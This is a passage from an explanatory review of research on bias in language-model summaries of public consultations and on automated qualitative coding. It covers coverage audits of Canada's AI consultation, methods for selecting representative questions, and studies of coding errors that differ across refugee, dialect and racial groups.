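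Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations had already lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. Measurement error may also contribute to the penalty, because BERTScore compared each English extract with the speech in its original language, and the researchers acknowledge that its underlying software works less well for less common languages. Scoring a translation known to be good against its original would show how much of the penalty comes from the measurement. Until someone does this, the language effect is the least certain of the study's results.

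The Claude models also covered left-of-centre groups more fully than others, after allowing for speaking order. Phi-4 showed the same difference only with the methods designed to reduce order bias, because its one-step summaries omitted too many speakers for any party difference to be visible. No one changed the party label on a speech to test its effect, so the difference could have another cause, such as left-of-centre speakers making points that are easier to summarise.

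According to Cunningham and colleagues, the party gap came from omission rather than misreporting. They measured how much of a speech appeared in the summary (recall) and how much of what the summary attributed to the speaker had support in the speech (precision). The gaps were mainly in recall. But they gave a perfect precision score to any speaker missing from the summary, because it contained nothing false about them. A party whose members the model often left out would therefore look accurately reported, even if the model garbled the few speeches it did include. Calculating precision only for speakers who appear in the summary would test misreporting more fairly.

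#### What reduced the bias

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the order bias. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered the scores of all speakers. Based on the published coefficients, the expected score of a speaker in the middle of the order fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Splitting the task into steps worked better. In the one-level method, the model summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then combined these notes. In the two-level method, the model merged all the issues into one summary, all the positions into another, and so on, before writing the final text.

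The two-level method consistently reduced the order bias, but the one-level method made it worse in the small models. By the same coefficients, the one-level method raised the score of Phi-4's last speakers from 0.19 to 0.55 and left the score of those in the middle at 0.08. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such methods consistently reduce the bias.

Even the two-level method made coverage more equal partly by covering the opening speakers less well. Claude Sonnet 4's score for the first speaker fell from 0.46 to 0.38, while its score for the middle rose from 0.17 to 0.26. That is probably a good trade-off for a parliament, where fairness between speakers matters. The method did not remove the party gap, and it did little for speakers of less common languages.

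### Can a model be made to keep rare views?

Instructions have had modest effects on how fairly summaries represent opinions, as they have with speakers. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5's prompt, the share of unfair summaries fell from 73% to 67% for election tweets but hardly changed for restaurant reviews. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) asked models to count the opinions on each side before writing. Adding this to a step-by-step prompt for GPT-4o mini reduced the share of unfair summaries from 55% to 51%. A simpler version raised Llama 3.1 8B's share from 57% to 62%, perhaps because a small model is bad at counting. Counting also requires someone to know the sides in advance, so it doesn't help with points nobody expected.

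Aghaebe and colleagues use an algorithm, rather than the model that writes the summary, to decide what to include. They tested this on film reviews. One model first labels each review as positive or negative on seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. The algorithm then finds the set of verdicts that disagrees least with all the reviews together, and a language model puts those verdicts into words. This made results more consistent across models, and weaker models improved the most. GPT-5 already handled disagreement reasonably well without it.

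The method has a serious limitation for minority opinions. If eight critics like the plot and two do not, the verdict "good plot" conflicts with two reviews and "bad plot" with eight. An algorithm that picks the verdict with the fewest conflicts will choose the majority's. A fixed list of seven aspects also leaves no place for unexpected points, which in a consultation might include the cleaner's walk in the dark.

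Models can represent minority opinions better when participants can object to their summaries. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a mediation system from 2024 in which one model drafts group statements, another predicts how many people will endorse them, and participants criticise the drafts. The system incorporated dissenting views instead of just appealing to the majority. However, it aimed for broad agreement rather than an accurate record of what people said, and one critic cited in the paper argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation. A council can also show people a draft, but most people who reply to a consultation never see the summary before the decision-makers do.

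## How can one check whose views a summary covers?

Suppose a council receives 100 submissions about a road scheme, of which 80 are about traffic, 15 about cost and 5 about disabled access. Its summary reads, "Most residents were worried about traffic, and some questioned the cost." The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the five people who wrote about disabled access.

To find views that a summary omits, one has to start from each submission and look for its views in the summary. Fact-checking would miss these omissions because it starts from the summary and looks for support in the submissions. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which analyses 1,260 comments on a US food-assistance rule, warns that standard accuracy scores can make an analysis look valid when nobody has examined whether it represents the public.

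| Group | Submissions | Covered by the summary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Cost | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Disabled access | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 95 | 95% |

If a summary misses five of 100 people, its average coverage is 95% whether those five all belong to one group or are scattered across three. The first case is much more worrying, so an audit has to report coverage for the worst-covered groups as well as the mean.

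### When the groups are known

Summaries cover many submissions only partly, so an auditor needs a rule for what counts as coverage. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses entailment, meaning that one text implies another. For example, "My wheelchair can't get up the kerb" implies "Some residents find the street hard to use". A program splits the summary into simple sentences and estimates the probability that each submission implies each sentence. It then averages these probabilities for each group.

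Their score for a single summary, **Equal Coverage**, is the average distance between the groups' figures and the overall figure, so a score of 0 means perfectly even coverage. In the road example, the summary has two points. Each traffic or cost submission implies one of them (0.5), and each access submission implies neither (0). The overall figure is 0.475, so the score is (0.025 + 0.025 + 0.475) ÷ 3, or 0.175. Nearly all of the score comes from the access group, which counts as much as the traffic group despite having only five people.

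A single summary may be uneven by chance. A second score, **Coverage Parity**, averages the signed differences over many summaries, so that random differences cancel out and a consistent bias remains. Almost all of the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested consistently favoured some political leaning, stance or sentiment. Those models are old now, but the scores work for any model.

Both scores require a group label for every submission. They can show that opponents of a plan were covered less well than supporters, but they can't reveal a neglected group that nobody labeled.

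### Finding neglected groups from the text

Participatory provenance, which Mahajan (2026) introduced in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, finds the groups in the submissions themselves.

1. An embedding model, the kind of program behind the similarity scores in the street-vendor test, converts every submission and every summary sentence into a list of numbers.
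2. The auditor compares each submission with every summary sentence and keeps the highest similarity. In symbols, the coverage of submission i is c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ), where eᵢ and sⱼ are the lists for the submission and for sentence j.
3. The auditor compares average coverage with a baseline, such as the coverage that randomly chosen text would achieve.
4. An algorithm sorts the submissions into regions of similar meaning, and a language model suggests a name for each region.
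5. The auditor flags every submission whose coverage is more than one standard deviation below the mean, then calculates the share of flagged submissions in each region.

Suppose the Station Street cleaner's comment has a similarity of 0.31 to the summary's sentence on traffic and 0.42 to its sentence on cost. Her coverage is the higher of the two, 0.42. If the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the threshold is 0.45, and her comment is flagged because its coverage is below that.

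The total number of flags is nearly meaningless because the threshold moves with the mean. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. The first version of the study, from April 2026, described 16.9% of submissions on one topic and 15.3% on another as effectively excluded, but an excellent summary could produce similar figures. It is more useful to look at where the flagged submissions are.

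### Canada's AI consultation

Mahajan applied the method to Canada's October 2025 consultation on its national AI strategy. The consultation drew more than 11,000 submissions, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, which complained that the official report did not make clear who held a view or how many people did. The innovation ministry had used several language models to analyse the responses. It said that human reviewers had "validated and refined" the results and that some of the report's text came directly from the AI system, as quoted in BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*.

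Outside auditors need the original submissions. Geist (2026) noted that the government had published its expert advisers' reports but not the public's survey responses. The responses were available under an open licence by the time of Mahajan's study.

The audit covered two topics: education and skills (2,496 records), and safe AI and public trust (2,757 records). The 5,253 records came from 2,861 participants, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics. The official summary of each topic was six sentences long.

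#### Two versions, two conclusions

In the April version, both official summaries did worse than the random baseline, by 9.1% and 8.0%. In a later version that supersedes this result, Mahajan reports that the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

The change of baseline probably explains much of the reversal. The April version compared six summary sentences with six whole submissions, each of which could combine answers to three questions. Longer texts are more likely to mention something other people wrote. The comparison is fairer when the lengths match, and the official summaries then look somewhat better than chance, though that is a low bar for a government report.

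#### Where coverage was low

Both versions found low coverage concentrated in two regions, criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. In April, Mahajan reported that 78.6% of submissions in the first region and 88.1% in the second were flagged. Several other regions had few or no flagged submissions.

The April version repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and the same regions came out worst. Results for individuals were less stable. The main model and the alternatives agreed on whether to flag a submission in 86% to 91% of cases, but because most submissions are never flagged, chance alone would produce about 73% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The audit therefore provides better evidence about regions than about individuals.

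Low coverage does not prove that the summary left the critics out. The summary on trust included a sentence about strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. Some critics may have scored low because their submissions were short. The shortest fifth of submissions scored about 0.04 lower than the rest after adjustment for other features of the text, and a comment such as "ban it in schools" gives an embedding model little to match. The evidence of an omission is stronger in education, where a separate check found that the summary included the case for workforce skills but not the opposing criticism of educational technology. The check used GPT-4o-mini, so a person should confirm the result by reading the flagged submissions next to the summary's six sentences.

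Mahajan also found that 154 people were flagged on both topics, when about 54 would be expected by chance. The April version interpreted this as a sign that some people's writing style makes them hard to represent on any subject. The overlap could also come from people's opinions, since someone who distrusts AI in government probably distrusts it in schools too.

Another of the April arguments is weaker because it relies on an imbalance that any short summary would show. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary came from participants, but only 13% of participants' key phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan called this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But the summary had 30 key phrases and the participants had 2,272, so even a perfectly fair selection would have high precision and low recall.

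#### Could a summary of the same length do better?

In the later version, Mahajan built alternative summaries from text in the submissions, no longer than the official ones. An algorithm chose the text using one part of the submissions, and Mahajan measured coverage on the rest. The alternatives had better coverage than the official summaries, both on average and among the worst-covered submissions, so lack of space does not fully explain the official summaries' gaps in coverage.

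The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the alternatives are extracts from participants' own submissions, selected for coverage. They may match other submissions partly because both are written informally. A set of extracts can also be harder to read than a written summary.

The audit's results cover only people who wrote in English, even though the country is bilingual, because a filter removed 71 responses on education and 83 on trust that appeared to be in French. The data also had no demographic information. Because people and models both worked on the official report, the audit cannot show which of them dropped the critics' points.

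### Can ten questions represent a hundred people?

Citizens' assemblies face a similar problem when participants propose hundreds of questions for an expert panel that has time for about ten. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) checks the chosen questions against **justified representation**, a condition from voting theory.

If n participants share k questions, a group of n/k people is large enough to deserve one. Let uᵢ(q) be the value of question q to participant i, and let vᵢ(W) be the value to that participant of the best question in the chosen set W. The set satisfies justified representation if, for every group S of at least n/k participants, there is no proposed question q such that

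minᵢ∈S uᵢ(q) > maxᵢ∈S vᵢ(W)

In other words, if a group deserves a question, no omitted question would serve every member better than the chosen set serves the group's best-served member.

Suppose the same 100 residents can put ten questions to the council's engineers, so a group of ten deserves one question. For simplicity, each resident gets a value of 1 from a question on their own subject and 0 from any other. If all ten questions are about traffic, the set fails because the 15 people concerned about cost would all prefer a cost question. Replacing one traffic question with a cost question is enough to pass, because the largest group with a complaint is then the five people concerned about access, which is fewer than ten.

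De and colleagues measure how well a set does by finding the largest group that could object and dividing its size by n/k. Their algorithm finds this group by checking every proposed question against the chosen set. Lower scores are better, and any score below 1 passes. The all-traffic set scores 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5, and the corrected set scores 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5.

#### Moderators, GPT-4o and an optimiser

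De and colleagues audited 12 past sessions from three online deliberations, one about American political reform and two that Meta held about AI. They compared the questions moderators chose with random selections, with questions GPT-4o generated from all the proposals, and with the most representative set of participants' questions that an optimisation program could find. The table gives averages calculated from their published results.

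| Set of questions | Average value (lower is better) | Range across sessions | Sessions below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.25 | 1.08–1.46 | 0 of 12 |
| Moderators' choice | 1.10 | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 attempts | 0.82 | 0.55–1.05 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 attempts | 0.44 | 0.28–0.58 | 12 of 12 |
| Best set of participants' own questions | 0.37 | 0.24–0.53 | 12 of 12 |

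The moderators' worst result came from a session with 293 proposals and places for 11 questions. A group of about 27 proposals, one eleventh of the total, was large enough to deserve a question, but the moderators left out a question that could have represented roughly 60.

De and colleagues write that the model's questions "consistently outperform" existing human-driven processes. This is true of the best of 100 attempts, but the average attempt did worse than the moderators in two of the 12 sessions. A council that generates one set and uses it unchecked could therefore get a less representative set than a person would have chosen. The comparison also favors the sets in the last two rows, because the researchers selected them using the same score that the table reports. Moderators may have had other aims, such as choosing questions that the experts could answer.

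De and colleagues estimated how much each participant valued a question from how close it was in meaning to the question that participant had proposed. Participants did not rate the chosen questions, and people who proposed no question were not counted. To check the method, De and colleagues tested three embedding models on pairs of questions from the website Quora. A pair that people had marked as duplicates scored higher than an unrelated pair about 87% of the time. This is good evidence that the models can identify similar questions, but it doesn't show that a participant would be satisfied with a similar one.

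#### Groups too small to count

Justified representation is a weak guarantee for minority opinions. The five residents concerned about access would not be entitled to a question unless the engineers answered at least 20. The guarantee is also weak for everyone else, because a few popular items can satisfy it and leave the remaining places unconstrained (*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, 2026). In the road example, one question on traffic and one on cost would be enough, and the other eight could be about anything. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each chosen item to represent about the same number of people. With ten questions for 100 residents, each question would represent about ten people, so the access group would still be too small.

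This may be acceptable for a panel with an hour to fill, but not for a regulator that has to answer every significant comment.

### Mentioned but distorted

A summary can leave out a person's view, or it can mention the subject they discussed but misstate their view. Cunningham and colleagues call the first error inclusion bias and the second hallucination bias. Coverage scores mostly detect inclusion bias.

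Similarity scores are especially weak here because opposing views can share a subject and nearly all their words, as in "residents welcomed the new bus stop" and "residents feared the new bus stop." *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to comments, used similarity to distinguish requirements that the agency had only edited from those it had modified. The method's agreement with human coders on this distinction was low (kappa = 0.137). Keyword search is even cruder because it misses paraphrases and counts shallow mentions, as *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) acknowledges about its own check.

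Testing whether a submission entails a statement in the summary should handle contradictions better, because opposing a bus stop does not imply welcoming it. But vague summaries can pass this test. A demand for wheelchair-accessible buses implies that "some residents raised inclusive design", so the submission would count as covered even though the summary leaves out the demand.

A summary can mislead readers even when everyone recognises their own view in it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) measures whether factions within a political party can recognise their views in a joint statement. It notes that blending minority concerns into one collective voice raises coverage but can hide disagreements that voters need to see. It recommends testing statements that list the points of dispute.

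### Removing a submission

Similarity shows that a summary sentence resembles someone's comment, but not that the comment influenced it. A **removal test** checks for influence by deleting the comment, generating the summary again and comparing the two summaries. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes using both removal tests and similarity scores, and placing more trust in a link between a comment and a sentence when the two methods agree. The proposed design has no results yet.

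As in a counterfactual test, a single rerun cannot rule out random variation. Suppose the council generates 20 summaries from all 100 submissions and 20 more without the five about access. If access appears in eight of the first set and none of the second, those five submissions clearly had an effect. If it appears in neither set, the summaries left out the concern those submissions raised.

Deleting one submission at a time works badly for common views. The summary will still mention traffic after one of the 80 traffic submissions is deleted, so that person's view can seem to be missing even though it is fully covered. Auditors should therefore delete whole groups of submissions as well as single ones. The test also can't detect distortion, because deleting a comment that the model completely misunderstood may still change the summary a lot.

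Time and cost should not be serious obstacles to removal tests. The proposal estimates that they would take about 15 minutes for 500 participants and 18 hours for 50,000, and would add 50 to 60% to the cost of tracing sources by similarity alone. Access is a harder problem, because only someone who can run the original system can remove a submission from its input. Where officials have edited the result, as in Canada, a rerun would not reproduce their edits.

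### Asking the people who spoke

The author of a comment is often the best person to notice that a summary has distorted it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* gives an invented example in which 12 of 200 participants argue for disability access to transport. The draft summary mentions "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that their main point was wheelchair-accessible vehicles and chooses one of three new wordings. The system records the change.

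Under the proposed rules, each participant could challenge three clauses per round, and members of small groups could challenge more. In a group of 12 among 200 participants, each member could challenge nearly five. The group would find it much harder to force a reconsideration of the whole text, because the suggested threshold is 20% of active participants and the group makes up only 6%. The threshold rule needs an exception for groups too small to reach it on their own.

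Asking people whether they feel represented also does not show whether a summary includes their views. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the originals. Among 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who agreed that their voice is heard in local government rose from 28% to 46% after they used the tool, but they did not become more likely to believe that public comment influences council decisions. The study did not measure how much of the speakers' comments the summaries contained, and a well-written summary might raise that share while leaving people out. Citations let readers check what a summary includes, but a list of uncited comments would be more useful for finding what is missing.

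Even the model judge trained for DeliberationBank agreed only weakly with people's own ratings, so model judges are a poor replacement for participants. If a council asks everyone, those with the most time and confidence are the most likely to reply. It could instead use a coverage score to find the worst-covered regions, then ask a random sample of people from each what the summary got wrong or left out. Staff would have to read a sample of the anonymous submissions themselves, because the council could not contact the people who wrote them.

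## Do a model's coding errors differ between groups of speakers?

People who code interviews with refugees and their neighbours usually want to compare the two groups, and a model can distort that comparison if it makes different errors for each. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) tested for this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, which studied Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees live near Bangladeshi hosts.

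### Parents' hopes in Cox's Bazar

The study draws on 2,407 interviews in which parents described their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists read some transcripts closely to develop a codebook, then coded 789 interviews answer by answer. The analysis uses 19 of their 25 codes.

Some of the distinctions are subtle. Wanting a son to become a doctor is an "ambition" because the goal is concrete, while wanting him to live with dignity is an "aspiration". Other codes record whether parents have the money, information or ability to pursue these hopes, or whether they rely on God.

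Ashwin and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 code the same answers. Each prompt defined one code, gave four worked examples and asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. For each code, the researchers also trained a small classifier on the sociologists' decisions about which answers get that code. On 200 interviews held back from training, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.542, compared with 0.414 for ChatGPT and 0.290 and 0.274 for the Llama models.

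None of these scores is high. ChatGPT's accuracy was 90.9%, but accuracy is misleading for rare codes. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), coding errors can bias a later analysis even when accuracy is above 90%.

### Rare codes, counted too often

All three language models assigned most codes too often. When a code is rare, even a low error rate can cause this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers mention migration. A model that finds 16 of them and wrongly adds the code to 5% of the other answers will assign it to 65 answers, more than three times the true number, even though it is right about 95% of all answers.

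Over-counting also distorts comparisons between codes. The ratio of secular to religious aspirations was about 1.2 in the sociologists' coding and about 3 in ChatGPT's. Someone relying on ChatGPT would wrongly conclude that secular aspirations were far more common than religious ones.

The two codes were about equally rare, so rarity can't explain that difference. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that it reflects biases the models learned from their training data. The prompts may also have contributed. Each covered only one code, so ChatGPT judged whether each label could apply to a hope without having to choose between secular and religious.

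### Testing whether errors follow the speaker

If ChatGPT over-counted secular aspirations by the same amount for everyone, a comparison of refugees and hosts would still come out right. To check, Ashwin and colleagues calculated an error for each interview and each code:

error = share of answers the sociologists gave the code − share the model gave it

A negative error means that the model over-counted. The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how the error changes with each characteristic of the speaker while the others stay the same:

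errorᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × refugeeᵢ + β₂ × schoolingᵢ + … + uᵢ

The constant β₀ is the error that all speakers share, and uᵢ is the part of the error that the characteristics can't explain. The slope β₁ is the difference in error between refugees and hosts. There were 12 characteristics in all, including income, the sex of the eldest child and experience of trauma. An F-test shows whether the slopes, taken together, are larger than chance would produce.

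In the Station Street example, each group had 100 residents, 40 of them opponents, but the model counted 50 opponents in group A and 30 in group B. The average error is −0.10 in group A and +0.10 in group B, so the slope for belonging to group B is 0.20, the same size as the false gap between the groups.

The table gives counts and averages from the regressions in the study's appendix, which cover 667 interviews. At the 5% significance level, about one code in 19 would fail by chance.

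| | Codes that failed the F-test | Codes with a significant refugee slope | Average size of the refugee slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 1.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 1.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 8 of 19 | 1 of 19 | 1.3 points |
| Small classifiers | 1 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 0.8 points |

The language models failed far more often than chance would explain, but not always because of who was speaking, since one of the 12 characteristics was the survey round. ChatGPT's error on secular aspirations differed by 8.8 percentage points between rounds, but did not differ significantly between refugees and hosts. The difference between rounds would mislead anyone comparing them, but it isn't a bias against a group of people. On refugee status alone, the classifiers had nearly as many significant errors as ChatGPT, though theirs were about half as large on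 average.

ChatGPT's errors varied more clearly with parents' schooling, a pattern the study does not discuss in detail. The relationship was statistically significant for five codes. ChatGPT over-counted "no ambition", low ability and low awareness of information more for parents with less schooling, and over-counted high educational ambitions and secular aspirations more for parents with more schooling. For "no ambition", the difference was 0.6 points per year of schooling, or 6 points between a parent with none and a parent with ten years. These errors exaggerate differences that a stereotype of uneducated parents would predict. But they could also arise if, for example, parents with less schooling gave shorter answers that ChatGPT misread as a lack of ambition.

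The models also showed bias on different codes. ChatGPT's errors varied with the speaker's characteristics for secular aspirations but not for marriage, while the Llama models showed the opposite pattern. Switching models can therefore change the direction of a bias as well as its size, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also argues.

### A result that changed sign

Ashwin and colleagues show that such errors can change a study's findings. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's codes, refugees did so less often than hosts, but the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher using ChatGPT would probably have wrongly reported no difference.

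A researcher who relied on ChatGPT's codes would have published a false finding about boys and girls. ChatGPT coded educational ambitions as low significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy. The sociologists' codes showed no significant difference, and the estimate was in the opposite direction. When the classifiers extended the human codes to the full set of interviews, the estimate was again opposite to ChatGPT's and was marginally significant.

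A model can distort the gap between two groups even if it codes both in the same way. Suppose 40% of refugees and 20% of hosts hold a view. In both groups, a model finds 80% of the people who hold it and wrongly applies the code to 5% of those who don't. It will report that 35% of refugees and 20% of hosts hold the view, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. The regression test would detect this because the errors are related to group membership, but they are related only because the groups hold the view at different rates.

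Shrinkage of this kind could account for much of the refugee result, since ChatGPT's estimate was not significantly different from zero. It can't easily explain the result for boys, where ChatGPT's codes showed a significant difference in the opposite direction from the human codes. An analyst can tell the two problems apart by calculating recall and the rate of false additions separately for each group. If both rates are the same across groups, the model is inaccurate but not biased toward any group.

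### The case for small classifiers

The regression test requires human codes. Ashwin and colleagues argue that anyone who has already produced them might as well train classifiers on them instead of using a language model.

Ashwin and colleagues' method, iQual, tries several simple algorithms for each code and several ways of turning text into numbers, from word counts to representations of meaning. It keeps the combination that best predicts human codes not used in training. The chosen classifiers then code the remaining 1,618 interviews. The larger sample gave more precise estimates than the 789 human-coded interviews alone and did not change the conclusions. The researchers also had ChatGPT write extra training examples by rewording real answers, but the average F1 stayed at 0.541.

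The classifiers' better F1 scores are solid evidence because they come from interviews held back from training, but their near-perfect record on the bias test is less certain. That test used 667 interviews, and the researchers had held back only 200, so at least 467 must have been available for training. The appendix also describes the predictions for human-coded interviews as "in-sample". A classifier should make fewer errors on answers it was trained on, so the comparison with ChatGPT favours the classifiers unless the researchers retrained them for this test.

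The classifiers also had much more information about what the sociologists meant, because they were trained on hundreds of coded interviews, while the language models got a definition and four examples. Some of those examples were poorly suited to Cox's Bazar. The prompt for "high ability" gave the examples of a parent who sends his son to a science summer camp every year and another who helps with extracurricular activities for a college application. Examples from the real interviews might have helped the models considerably.

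#### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), includes Llama 3 among its keywords, but the abstract reports no separate result for it. The abstract still concludes that classifiers produce less error and bias, but it slightly softens the preprint's recommendation to train one, from "probably preferable" to "may be preferable".

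Newer models come closer to human coders. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, tested six models on answers by aspiring school principals and found strong agreement with trained scorers when the models were more capable and the prompts more detailed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that coding quality depends mainly on the text and the coding rule rather than on the coder. But *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used GPT-4o and two open models to code German survey answers and concluded that off-the-shelf models are not necessarily better than other computational methods.

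Better average agreement should leave less room for group-dependent error, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are evenly spread.

#### Did translation cause the errors?

The models coded English machine translations of interviews held in Bengali or Rohingya. The Rohingya interviews were first transcribed into Bengali, so refugees' words probably went through one more translation than hosts' words. Translation could therefore have caused some of the difference in error. Unlike a language model given four invented examples, a classifier can partly adapt to consistent mistranslations because it learns from the same translated text.

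Current models may not need the translation. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 coded texts in nine languages, and native speakers checked 542 of them. Kappa for the main code ranged from 0.77 in French to 0.97 in Arabic and Hindi. The texts were chatbots' replies to questions about abuse, which are much tidier than a parent's spoken answer. The results also don't show how well the models understand Rohingya. Still, it now seems worth having a current model code the Bengali transcripts directly, for comparison.

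#### The cost of training data

The interviews averaged 12.6 answers each, so the sociologists had to read about 10,000 answers and consider 25 codes for each. Few councils could afford that, and a consultation with 300 responses wouldn't have enough text to train a model anyway.

Checking a model for bias also takes a large hand-coded sample. Even with 667 interviews, the margin of error on ChatGPT's refugee slope for low educational ambition was about 1.5 points either way, nearly as large as the slope. A team that codes 50 comments by hand could find a large bias, but not one of this size. This supports Ashwin and colleagues' argument, since a sample large enough to detect a small bias may also be large enough to train a classifier. The human codes can also be used to adjust a language model's estimates.

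### When the human codes are biased

A classifier trained on human codes also learns the coders' mistakes. The best-known example is offensive-language detection. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic in widely used datasets, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American.

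When Sap and colleagues told people which dialect a tweet was probably in, they became significantly less likely to label it offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from the labellers. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

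Also in 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse more often for African American English than for standard English. More recently, in *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used small classifier, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average. The number of harmless comments this would remove depends on the score at which a platform hides comments. A consultation tool that filters out offensive language before the analysis, as the one in Greater Cambridge does, could exclude people before anyone codes their responses.

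Large language models can make errors with dialect. Zhu and colleagues used small Llama models to find themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. They report that their human coders understood African American English, while the automated system focused too much on colloquialisms.

#### Dialect and stance

Errors in labelling offensiveness may not carry over to other kinds of coding. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, on tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They measured the difference in recall between tweets in African American English and standard English. For example, they compared the share of anti-Trump tweets that a model correctly identified in each dialect.

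The abstract states that the models associated African American English with opposition to Trump, but the results section reports "very little bias" and mentions this association only for one model, Flan-T5, where it was small. Average gaps ranged from 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 9 for Mistral. Chance alone would produce gaps of several points, because the 339 tweets in the dialect were spread over three politicians and two stances.

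The study could also have missed a real gap, because a program assigned the dialect labels. One published example of African American English contains "guess wat" and "u", which could just be hurried typing. If many tweets are in the wrong group, the two groups will look more alike than they are.

Dubreuil and colleagues found larger gaps between simple and complex writing, which they measured with a standard readability formula. In posts from a debating website, Mistral was about 40 points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the writing was simple. This kind of error could hurt the Station Street cleaner, who writes in short, plain sentences. But the evidence is thin, because only about 20 of the simple posts opposed marijuana if they were spread across topics and opinions like the rest.

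### Tests on newer models

None of the studies cited here has repeated the regression test on a model released in 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In that study, 431 people worked in teams of four on three online tasks, such as choosing an apartment or negotiating a plan for a fundraising event. The participants reported their own gender and race. GPT-4o and two trained people sorted 8,479 chat messages into five categories, such as sharing information or acknowledging a teammate.

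Hao and colleagues tested whether the chance that GPT-4o agreed with the more expert human coder depended on the speaker. Across all three tasks, neither gender nor race had a significant effect. This is good news for simple codes and short messages. The exceptions came from the negotiation task, where coding was hardest:

| Speakers | Kappa, two human coders | Kappa, GPT-4o and the expert | Messages |
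|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1,795 |
| Black | 0.47 | 0.44 | 253 |
| Hispanic | 0.41 | 0.57 | 106 |
| Asian | 0.63 | 0.48 | 176 |

GPT-4o agreed with the expert significantly less on Black participants' messages than on white participants' messages. Hao and colleagues argue that this gap does not reflect bias against Black participants, because GPT-4o agreed with the expert about as well as the second human coder did. They attribute the gap to GPT-4o doing unusually well on white participants' messages. That may be how the gap arose, but anyone who compares the two groups using GPT-4o's codes still has less accurate codes for Black participants, a difference the second human coder would not have introduced.

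For Asian participants, GPT-4o agreed with the expert significantly less than the second human did. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Small samples give erratic estimates, so the difference could be due to chance, especially after 12 comparisons of race and task. They also make real differences easy to miss, so moderate differences could exist even though the study found no overall effect.

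A more basic limitation is that the study measured how often GPT-4o was wrong but not the direction of its errors. The Station Street model would pass this test because it was equally accurate in both groups, even though it produced a false gap between them. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing individual categories would be more informative, but they had too few messages from each group to do it. A larger dataset would let researchers run the regression test on each category separately.

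*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared model error across groups of people who labelled the texts, rather than groups of people who wrote them. It found no significant differences after correcting for its 21 tests.

#### Where errors are likely to remain

Recent models might still make more errors with some groups of speakers than others. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 cases in which language models and people disagreed most about the quality of interview answers. In 19 of them, the speaker used language specific to a culture or context without explaining it, such as Marines referring to "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the models rated lower than people did. These figures don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose the largest disagreements. But communities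 differ in vocabulary and in how much they say to an interviewer, so either weakness could affect some groups more than others.

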